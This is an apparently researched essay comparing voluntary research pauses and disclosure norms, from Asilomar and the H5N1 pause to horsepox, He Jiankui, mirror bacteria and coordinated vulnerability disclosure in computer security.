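*Dependence on grants* could have discouraged biologists from breaking the moratorium before any formal rule existed. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, and panels of fellow scientists judged the proposals. A biologist known for breaking the moratorium might have had a later proposal judged by friends of the signatories. Nobody seems to have documented a threat to withhold grants, but biologists would hardly have needed one to see the risk. Peer pressure and money are also difficult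 to separate here, because a good reputation among colleagues helped biologists win grants.

The moratorium was easier to keep because it was short. The letter promised a meeting within months, which Watson had suggested announcing to limit the delay. Cook-Deegan compares the moratorium to a few laps of a motor race under the caution flag, which drivers accept more readily than a permanent limit on their engines. The letter also deferred only two types of experiment, partly to improve the chances that others would accept the list.

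But the scientists did not know how short the moratorium would be. Watson remembered wondering whether the delay would last six months or several years. His own work was delayed about two years, though for most of that time he was waiting under NIH's rules, and breaking them could have put grants at risk. Nobody knows whether a purely voluntary norm would have held that long, especially once laboratories began racing to clone the first mammalian genes.

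My reading of the dates is that neither lawsuits nor formal grant conditions can have produced the original restraint.

 They do not separate conscience from peer pressure, because almost everyone who might have felt the first was also exposed to the second.

### How did the pause become a condition of funding?

NIH's interim rules of February 1975 already applied to all the research it paid for, and the 1976 guidelines added administrative requirements. Each project needed a principal investigator who supervised safety and reported problems in writing to NIH and to a biosafety committee at the institution. Universities signed agreements with NIH that covered the experiments. A scientist who ignored these requirements could lose their funding.

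LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, thinks this leverage was one reason the system worked. In the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, Walters also credits the committee's public meetings and the wider range of members it added in late 1978. The National Library of Medicine adds that scientists felt a professional obligation and were already used to guidance from NIH committees. The funding rule therefore reinforced an existing habit of compliance.

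The guidelines did not bind private companies, and many people expected companies to ignore them. But Baltimore told Grace that everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation the committee made. That is a sweeping claim from memory, and nobody was checking companies systematically. It has some firmer support, since in 1980 and 1981 companies including Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent the committee their proposals for review, although a company could choose what to send.

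Grace's study attributes the companies' behaviour to social pressure in one place and to strong commercial incentives and larger safety budgets in another. A company that planned to sell insulin made by bacteria would have had a reputation to protect and could have expected a lawsuit if something went wrong, and a favourable review would have helped with both. Fredrickson believed the committee's reviews also helped prevent delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory. None of these incentives would apply to a person working anonymously with nothing to sell.

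NIH loosened the rules as evidence accumulated. Researchers created huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious harm, and they learned that genes also move between species in nature. But the 1976 guidelines included no clear procedure for revision, and Walters suggests that proposals to relax them could look like attempts to break them. By early 1979 Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that the process was too slow. Some of Asilomar's organisers later proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code. NIH kept them mandatory but relaxed them quickly, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

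Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most. The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so the episode is evidence that scientists can hold back, but not that holding back prevented a disaster. The guidelines' flexibility probably helped keep scientists compliant. Cook-Deegan thinks they would have broken the guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools were teaching them.

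## Did later pauses in biology hold, and who broke ranks?

The next well-documented pause began in January 2012, when influenza researchers agreed to stop work for 60 days on making bird flu more contagious. The pause lasted a year. Other small groups of biologists showed less restraint. In 2016 a Canadian laboratory built a relative of the smallpox virus from synthetic DNA. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and several well-known scientists had heard about his plans beforehand.

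### The bird flu pause

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds. It did not spread between people, but two research groups wanted to know whether it could evolve to. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. The US government funded both, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Each group produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

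US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, to review both papers. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. Approved researchers would still have received the full versions.

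On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced the pause in a letter, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012). They promised not to do research that would make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other flu research continued. The signatories came from several countries and included staff of US government laboratories.

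The signatories defended the work's safety and importance in the same letter, and said they wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments consider what to do. Nearly all of them therefore seem to have held back despite doubting the danger, which is stronger evidence for a norm than restraint by people who believed the work was dangerous.

The 60-day pause soon became open-ended. In February, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva recommended continuing it until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed. But 22 scientists and health officials from 11 nations also called for full publication of the papers, and in March the NSABB reversed its advice after reading revised versions. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 for publishing Fouchier's.

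The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. Ken Berns, one of its members, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, writing that there was no good international system for passing the details to those who needed them and that no agency was willing to run one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The attempt to withhold information had failed within months, while the pause on experiments continued. Selective publication needed an organisation to decide who could read the details, whereas a laboratory can pause by not running experiments.

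By summer Fouchier wanted to restart. He told reporters that if the United States needed another year, "I don't think it's wise that the whole world is waiting" (*Will bird flu studies resume?*, Canadian Poultry). In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that some countries had now settled their conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for every government. They wrote that scientists in those countries should resume, while those in countries that had not decided should hold off. In January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*.

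### How much of the restraint was voluntary?

Funders strongly influenced the extension. Nature's *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw* attributes to Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had paid for the work, the description that the pause affected only a handful of groups, most of them funded by NIH. On 31 July 2012 Fauci told flu researchers in New York that they should continue the pause until there had been an "open and transparent process" of public discussion. He added that US agencies could not yet support lifting it for federally funded science, according to GBH's *NIH official calls for extension of moratorium on bird flu experiments* (2012). The Independent described "intense pressure" from senior US officials. Fauci was formally making a recommendation, but a researcher who restarted that August would have defied the field's main funder.

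A US funding rule affected who could resume research when the voluntary pause ended in January 2013. Laboratories in the Netherlands, Canada, China and elsewhere were free to resume, but laboratories in the United States, and foreign ones with US funding, still had to wait for a federal decision, according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*.

The first 60 days look more voluntary. The United States had no general policy on making pathogens more transmissible at the time, and some signatories were funded by their own governments. Still, they faced a hostile public debate while a federal board was deciding what to advise about two of their papers, so a short pause was also in their interest. It probably disrupted most signatories' work little, because they could still analyse data, write papers and do other flu research.

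No breach has come to light. The letter set up no inspections, but breaches would have been hard to hide for long because the few groups able to do the experiments knew one another, needed specialised high-security laboratories, and would eventually have wanted to publish. The weak point was deciding when to end the pause. The people who had promised to pause made that decision themselves, before the public process Fauci had asked for was complete, whereas a deference norm would have given someone else a say.

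### From a researchers' pause to a federal ban

In February 2013, a month after the pause ended, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for funding H5N1 research of this kind. Each proposal had to meet seven conditions, and officials above the funding agency had to approve it. The first condition, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Otherwise a laboratory might create a disease that would never have existed, and the research would mainly protect people against that disease.

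Laboratory accidents led to much stricter control. In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu strain with H5N1. Although none of these incidents involved an enhanced virus, in October the White House stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, with an exception for urgent work. Unlike the pauses of 1974 and 2012, this pause did not need the researchers' agreement. Fouchier and Kawaoka belonged to a group called Scientists for Science, which insisted that such research was safe and essential. A rival group, the Cambridge Working Group, wanted to curtail it until someone had measured the risks properly.

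The funding pause lasted over three years, until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals that would create or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, called the framework a step in the right direction but complained that it was unclear who carried out the reviews and how. A broader policy followed in May 2024 but, like its predecessors, applied only to government-funded research. Epstein criticises it for dropping the condition about natural evolution.

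President Trump's executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement. NIH told grantees to identify projects that might be dangerous and suspended funding for those projects. About 40 remained paused in September 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese report on the policy, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The current policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research (United States Government, 2026). The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that produces, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily and reviving an extinct one. Research that might fall under this definition needs a recommendation from an independent review body before an agency can fund it.

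The sanctions are much heavier than anything biologists faced in 1974 or 2012. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work falls under the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The ban has two large gaps. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although ignoring this advice may affect later applications. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The ban therefore leaves out almost entirely a person using an AI model at home without a grant.

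Parts of the system also depend on guidance from each agency. The policy gives two deadlines for this guidance in different places, 120 days and 180 days, which fall in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. Projects that NIH has flagged stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In August, NIH published a draft policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar and took comments until 19 October, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

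Scientists disagree about whether this is an improvement. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Scientists who cannot tell what a rule forbids may avoid harmless work or stop taking the rule seriously.

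### Did horsepox show the unilateralist's curse?

Federal funding rules could not have stopped the horsepox experiment, because Tonix, an American drug company, paid for it, hoping to make a safer smallpox vaccine. In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta assembled the virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox does not make people ill and probably no longer exists in nature, but it is closely related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The same approach could in principle recreate variola, which officially survives only in two secure laboratories.

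Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, traces how news of the horsepox experiment came out. Evans described the experiment at a WHO meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and *Science* publicized it widely that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. US rules on risky research did not cover the experiment because horsepox was not on the list of pathogens and the funding was private.

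Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined 100 scientists who each decide, impartially and in good faith, whether making horsepox would benefit humanity. In the model used earlier, if the act is moderately harmful (V = −2), each scientist has a 2.3% chance of wrongly approving it, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 goes ahead.

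The argument is less convincing as an explanation of the Alberta case. Lewis's 100 scientists are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that other laboratories considered making horsepox and declined. The researchers were also not impartial in his sense, since both were paid consultants for Tonix and co-inventors on related patent applications. Their commercial interests could have made them too optimistic even if nobody else had been able to do the work.

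The paper's publication fits the pattern somewhat better. Several journals could have published it, and Inglesby observes that a dangerous paper needs only one willing journal to be published, even if many others turn it down. But the two journals that rejected this paper may have had ordinary scientific reasons.

Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, defended their work. They said talented scientists could already have worked out the approach from published research, and that using it still took advanced training and facilities few people had. They also thought the benefits of such technology, including possible cancer treatments, should be weighed against the risks. In their view, attempts to block technologies had always failed, so governments should control dangerous products instead, as Canada does by making possession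 of variola a crime.

Noyce and Evans recount that they told WHO of their research interests, obtained their university's approvals and a legal review, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. Inglesby replies that Evans sat on WHO's advisory committee for smallpox research but neither sought its approval nor informed it until the work was finished. Evans suggested that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the significance of what they were approving. The committee was the group best placed to object, but Evans's membership and personal contact with its members did no good because nobody had to use them before the experiment began.

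A conversation with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) might have made the experiment unnecessary. According to Inglesby, the agency held a natural sample of the virus and later said it would have shared it. Lentzos reports that the CDC would not allow the team to use the sample commercially. Both accounts could be true if the CDC was offering it for research only. Synthesizing the virus gave the researchers what they called "commercial freedom to operate".

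Experts still disagree about how much harm the paper did. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the chance of someone recreating smallpox, but he had been the paper's academic editor. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy, a member of the WHO committee, said the paper contained things he would not have known how to do. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

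Evans did not break a moratorium or a deference norm, because virologists had never agreed on one for this kind of work. Inglesby proposed creating a norm against experiments that could add to pandemic risk without a clear benefit, but public criticism did little to establish one. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) reports that hardly anyone seemed to notice when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. The more lasting response to Evans's experiment was technical. It prompted the US government and DNA suppliers to consider stronger screening of orders, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes.

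### What did He Jiankui's colleagues know?

Human gene editing had a much clearer norm. In December 2015 an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences concluded that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 also prohibited such editing, though they carried little penalty.

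He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway and edited a gene called CCR5 in embryos from couples in which the man had HIV, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project on 25 November 2018, days before a second summit, held in Hong Kong, and He then announced the birth of twin girls. A third child was born the following year.

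Several American scientists had known parts of the story for months:

- Matthew Porteus of Stanford learned early in 2018 that He intended to go ahead. He told him at length that this was reckless and assumed that the criticism had worked.
- Stephen Quake, also of Stanford and once He's supervisor, knew of the plan and received an email in April 2018 saying that a woman was pregnant.
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, received similar news that month. According to the Associated Press, he objected to the project and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." He remained an adviser until the story broke.
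- Michael Deem of Rice University, He's former doctoral supervisor, was more closely involved. He told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent.

None of them alerted the public or, as far as anyone knows, the Chinese authorities. Stanford later cleared its researchers of taking part in the work and said they had raised serious concerns with He. Some of those who knew had promised confidentiality, and it was not at all obvious whom to tell. In 2021 a WHO expert committee recommended a confidential system for reporting such research.

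Private criticism helped persuade Paul Berg to give up his experiment in 1971, but He Jiankui heard similar objections and carried on. This may be partly because the two men expected different reactions from their colleagues. He Jiankui hired an American publicist and recorded videos for the announcement, so he seems to have expected fame, with some controversy. Concern for reputation restrains people only when they think a breach will damage it, and scientists often become famous by being first.

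The sanctions against He Jiankui were severe but came after the gene-edited babies were born. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and it sentenced both colleagues. China then made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime from March 2021. He left prison in 2022 and soon set up another laboratory.

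The penalties and the general condemnation may have deterred others, since no further births from edited embryos are known. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use, and in May 2025 three gene-therapy bodies asked for one lasting ten years. But later that year American start-ups were openly raising money to study embryo editing, putting the norm under pressure again. Investors pay for this work, so a rule that depends on public grants would not affect it.

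### Two promises from 2024

Biologists have since tried to agree on restraint before anyone has done the dangerous work. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. The molecules of living things have a consistent left- or right-handed form, and those of a mirror bacterium would have the opposite form. Immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. Some of the 38, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards mirror cells and stopped.

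They asked other researchers not to try to build a mirror organism and funders not to pay for it, but they did not oppose making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Nobody has a mandate to check on laboratories. When they wrote, a complete mirror organism was probably at least a decade away, and building one would take a large, expensive project that colleagues and funders would probably notice. The early steps would be harder to spot because they overlap with legitimate work on mirror molecules.

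Scientists continued the discussion at international meetings in 2025, including one at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. The US policy of July 2026 listed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which made part of the request a condition of federal funding. As of September 2026, no government had banned the work by law, and some scientists thought a ban was premature, according to 虎嗅网.

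Nobody has created a mirror bacterium, but this is weak evidence of the norm's strength, because nobody has been able to create one. The scientists who dropped their projects are better evidence, since they gave up work they had wanted to do. But they did so because they had changed their minds about the danger, so they have not yet shown that they would defer to a group they disagreed with.

The other promise came from researchers who use AI to design proteins. In March 2024, more than 90 of them signed a set of voluntary commitments, and the number of signatories later passed 170. They promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to report worrying practices, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

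The promise about DNA is the easiest to check, because suppliers keep records of their customers, but no organisation audits the signatories. The promise to avoid harmful research barely addresses the unilateralist's curse, because each signatory still decides what counts as harmful, and well-meaning people would try to avoid harm without signing anything. That promise would work better as a deference norm if signatories agreed to wait whenever, for example, a panel of their colleagues objected.

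An October 2025 study in *Science* showed both the value and the limits of the DNA promise. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed the DNA coding for them. The team could have published at once, but it held back until it had privately warned suppliers and helped them improve the software, which then caught most of the redesigned sequences but not all. It also restricted access to the most sensitive material. But many protein-design programs are free to download, and many more people use them than signed the promise. Since the 2026 policy does not ban purely computational design, the field still relies heavily on voluntary promises.

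### How do the cases compare?

The bird flu pause held best of the five cases, but it also had the easiest conditions. Nearly everyone who could do the experiments was known by name, most of them depended on one funder, and the promise was specific enough for colleagues to recognise a breach. The horsepox and He Jiankui cases show that a small field is not enough. In both, one team could act before its peers had any effective way to stop it, and private money or the hope of fame outweighed the peers' disapproval.

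| Case | Size of group | Could others detect a breach? | Sanctions | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 pause | 39 signatories; a handful of active groups | Probably, through colleagues, funders or publication | None in the letter; possible loss of funding | Planned for 60 days; lasted a year | No known breach |
| Horsepox | Few laboratories had the skills | Yes, but only once the team disclosed it | Public criticism | No agreed pause | One team made and published the virus |
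| Embryo editing | Unknown; many clinics and laboratories | Several peers knew but did not report it | Dismissal, prison and fines | Norm since 2015 | Three children born; no later births known |
| Mirror bacteria | 38 authors; nobody yet able to act | Probably for a whole organism, less so for early steps | Loss of US federal funding since 2026 | Since 2024, with no end date | Some researchers stopped; capability untested |
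| AI protein design | Over 170 signatories; many more users | DNA orders partly; computer work hardly | None in the commitments | Since 2024, with no end date | Compliance unknown |

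## How did security researchers come to withhold what they find?

Security researchers have held back dangerous details for decades, much longer than the biologists' pauses of 1974 and 2012 lasted. They also give up less than the biologists who went without experiments during those pauses, because they still do the work and tell whoever can fix the problem, and delay only the publication.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's passwords. An *exploit* is a program or technique that uses the flaw, and a *patch* is a change that removes it. A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can compare the old and new versions for clues to the flaw. An *embargo* is an agreed period in which those who know of a flaw keep it secret, usually so that a patch can be released first.

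The finder usually starts by sending a private report to the vendor, the company or project responsible for the software. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, gives the vendor 90 days to release the patch under its *90+30 policy*. If the patch comes out on day 47, for example, users get 30 days to install it, and the team publishes the technical details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the vendor has promised one within another 14 days. Project Zero (2019) sets a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

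Reporting a flaw privately, and publishing it only after a fix or a deadline, is called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Researchers and vendors argued for more than twenty years before they settled on it.

### From an unwritten custom to a deadline

In 1988 the Morris worm showed how easily an attack could spread across the internet. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency then funded a group to coordinate responses, as Schneier (2000) recounts. The group became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which takes reports of security flaws from the people who find them and passes the reports to vendors.

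Many researchers preferred *full disclosure*, which meant publishing everything at once, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that administrators needed the details to defend their systems, and that vendors would not hurry unless the public knew.

In June 2000 a researcher using the name rain forest puppy offered a written compromise in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). Vendors had complained that nobody gave them a chance, or that researchers had ignored some "unwritten" standard of advance notice. The second version, rain forest puppy's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), drew on more than 400 suggestions. It gave a vendor five working days to reply and asked for an update at least every five days after that. A vendor that kept in contact could have whatever time it reasonably needed, but if it went silent, the finder could publish. A finder could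 adopt the policy without joining anything, by linking to it in the first email.

CERT/CC set a firmer limit that October. It would publish every flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual cases (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*).

Microsoft wanted more restraint from researchers. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed full disclosure for helping people write five recent worms, which had done billions of dollars of damage. Each worm used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published file names. Culp likened publishing such instructions to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Levy (2001) replied that the cinema was on fire. But by Culp's own account, vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few people had installed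 them. Waiting for a patch before publishing would therefore not have prevented the attacks, and researchers would have had to keep the instructions private afterwards too.

The argument resumed in 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Attackers used the flaw against more than 10,000 machines, according to Microsoft figures in eWEEK's *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues*. Breaking the norm did not end Ormandy's career, and he later became a prominent member of Project Zero. Some researchers went further than he had and formed a "Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective", which promised to publish everything its members found in their free time.

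In July 2010, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". A Microsoft manager admitted in Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that the practice was the same under a new name. The old name had implied that anyone who disclosed flaws differently was irresponsible, so people argued about the finder's character instead of the flaw. Microsoft accepted early publication when attacks were under way, but it still set no deadline for vendors.

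Google's researchers had followed vendors' timetables for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero therefore adopted its 90-day deadline. Sophos' *Google's Project Zero highlights patch quality with policy tweak* notes that this falls between the 45 days allowed by US-CERT, a government response team, and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers.

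The custom also gained two international standards, ISO 29147 on disclosing vulnerabilities and ISO 30111 on how vendors handle them. Art Manion of CERT/CC, an editor of both, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was "largely a solved problem", but that disclosure involving many vendors was not.

### What do finders get in return?

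Researchers who keep a flaw quiet can expect a fix, public credit and sometimes money. RFPolicy reminded vendors that researchers did not have to wait before publishing, and warned that a vendor who failed to give credit might get no notice of the next flaw. Credit helps researchers find work and become known in the field, and a short delay does not threaten it much unless someone else publishes first.

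RFPolicy strongly discouraged payment, because a person who asks for money while holding a dangerous secret can look like a blackmailer. A *bug bounty* avoids this problem because the vendor first makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports.

Finders also need protection from the companies they are helping, since testing someone else's system can be illegal. Many vendors now publish a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against a finder who follows stated rules. Without one, a finder may prefer to publish anonymously. The Spurned Researcher Collective said its members wanted to avoid retaliation against themselves or their employers.

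The deadline prevents the vendor from keeping the finder quiet indefinitely. Because the finder has promised a date, they have no reason to judge each flaw afresh, which removes much of the private judgment that produces the unilateralist's curse. The deadline also makes deferring easier for a finder who thinks the public should know at once, because the wait will end.

The drawback is that some flaws become public while users have no defence. By July 2025 this had happened to 95 of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero counted, or 4.5%. The team argues that these releases help attackers very little, because a typical report covers only one of the several flaws needed for a real attack. But the team is judging its own policy, and its argument would not hold for a flaw that is easy to exploit by itself.

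Vendors usually meet the deadline, helped by the extension. Since the extension became available in February 2015, they have fixed 84.5% of the flaws Project Zero reported within 90 days and another 12.4% within the extra 14 days. The first figure is almost the same as the 85% that Google (2015) reported for the team's first 154 fixes. Vendors do seem to have become faster, with the average fix taking 67 days in 2019 and 52 in 2021, according to Schoen (2022). But the samples were small and the team's choice of targets changed, so part of the improvement may not be real. Schoen also warns that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports differently because they know the team will publish. A researcher without Google's backing might wait longer for a fix.

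### Dan Kaminsky's telephone calls

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as google.com into the numeric addresses computers use, while he was trying to speed up video streaming. A forger could send people to a fake site by answering a server's request for an address before the real reply arrived, but first had to guess the request's identification number from about 65,000 possibilities. Servers store the answers they receive, so a forger normally got few chances. Kaminsky made the server ask about names that did not exist, such as 1.google.com, and each new name gave him another guess. His test attacks could succeed in ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

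Kaminsky phoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation supported the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the flaw within a minute and told him never to describe it again over an unsecured phone. Katie Moussouris recalls in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that Kaminsky also asked her, while she was at Microsoft, to help gather the people who could fix it. On 31 March engineers from the main DNS suppliers met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Some had flown in without knowing what the flaw was.

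*Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) reports that CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors, first with a survey that gave no details and later with a technical account. On 8 July the vendors released their patches together. The patches added a second random number for the forger to guess, which raised the possible combinations to about a billion without making Kaminsky's trick obvious.

The secret had lasted 14 weeks without a known leak. But Kaminsky now needed silence from people who had not been at the meeting. He asked other researchers not to speculate for 30 days, until he could explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference in August. Several resented the request. Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security publicly doubted that the announcement was significant, and Dino Dai Zovi thought that publicizing the flaw while keeping its details secret looked self-interested. After Kaminsky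 explained the danger to them on a conference call, both changed their minds.

On 21 July, 13 days after the patches, the German researcher Halvar Flake posted a guess about the flaw. He thought open speculation would help people understand the attacks they might face. Matasano, which knew the details, then published a post confirming his guess. The firm removed the post and apologised, explaining that it had gone up by mistake, according to *Kaminsky DNS Flaw Details Leaked Accidentally* (Prince, 2008). By then, copies had spread. Working exploits appeared two days later, and CERT/CC had confirmed attacks by 30 July.

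Kaminsky persuaded his critics through personal contact, but this also meant that more people could leak the secret. Flake had promised nothing, and he worked from public information. Schneier wrote in *The DNS Vulnerability* that too many people knew the secret for it to last, and that he was surprised it had lasted so long.

The restraint still did some good. Faber measured home users' connections and found about 70% vulnerable when the patches came out and 47% after the first weekend. Most machines that would get the patch had it within a month, so Faber concluded that the planned 30 days would have been enough. The leak let attackers start before patching had finished, but they would have found far more unprotected machines if Kaminsky had published in March. Moussouris wrote in October 2026 that the research community is now too large for anyone to ask it politely for silence, as Kaminsky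 did.

### How did the practice reach strangers?

The community had been growing for years before AI tools arrived. eWEEK's *When to Shed Light*, written when Bugtraq was still a main channel for news of flaws, complained that publicity had attracted less experienced and less disciplined people, who published before patches were available. In 2017 the US government's database recorded 14,650 new vulnerabilities, and a commercial one recorded over 20,000. Kaminsky's method of telephoning the right people could not have handled that many.

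Published disclosure policies made researchers less dependent on knowing someone at a company. They can now look up where to send a report, how long to wait and what the company promises in return. Bounty platforms such as HackerOne also act as intermediaries, handling reports for many organisations, including the US Department of Defense. A researcher with no reputation can still have a report considered and, where there is a bounty, be paid for it.

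Some of these finders have been anonymous to the public. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, by the security writer known as Jericho, lists six independent finders of a single Windows flaw in 2009. It names four of them and their employers. The other two were anonymous contributors to the Zero Day Initiative and to a similar programme at the company iDefense. Payment can therefore encourage restraint in people who get no public credit, though the people running a programme usually know more than a username about those they pay.

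The six finders are also an early example of parallel discovery, and Jericho notes that others may have found the same flaw and kept it for their own use. Project Zero gives this possibility as a reason for having a deadline, since every extra week of secrecy leaves users exposed if attackers already know about the flaw.

Nobody can calculate what share of the people who find flaws comply, because those who sell a flaw to attackers or use it themselves do not report it. The best evidence covers organisations that CERT/CC had already told about a flaw. Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by them in over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. That is a very good record even if he missed many. But most of these organisations were vendors who wanted time to fix their own products, so they had more reason to stay quiet than an outsider with a discovery to announce.

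### Embargoes that failed before AI

A secret that many organisations share can easily leak even when each one is reliable. If 150 organisations know the details and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping them private, there is only a 22% chance that all of them will. For a 50% chance, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown nearly held. These flaws in processors from Intel and other makers let a program read memory it should not have been able to reach. Project Zero reported them in June 2017 and extended its usual 90-day deadline because the fixes were complicated. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but The Register broke the story on 2 January, according to Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*. Hints had been appearing since November. The biggest public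 clues were patches to Linux, whose developers work in the open, and one observer noticed that they looked like a security fix being rushed to meet a deadline, as Willison (2018) records.

Manion thought the companies had guarded this secret too closely. None of them warned CERT/CC or US-CERT, according to SecurityWeek, so the people responsible for protecting hospitals and power networks learned of the flaws when the public did. Some patches made computers crash or fail to start. CERT/CC prefers to tell more organisations and accept a higher risk of leaks.

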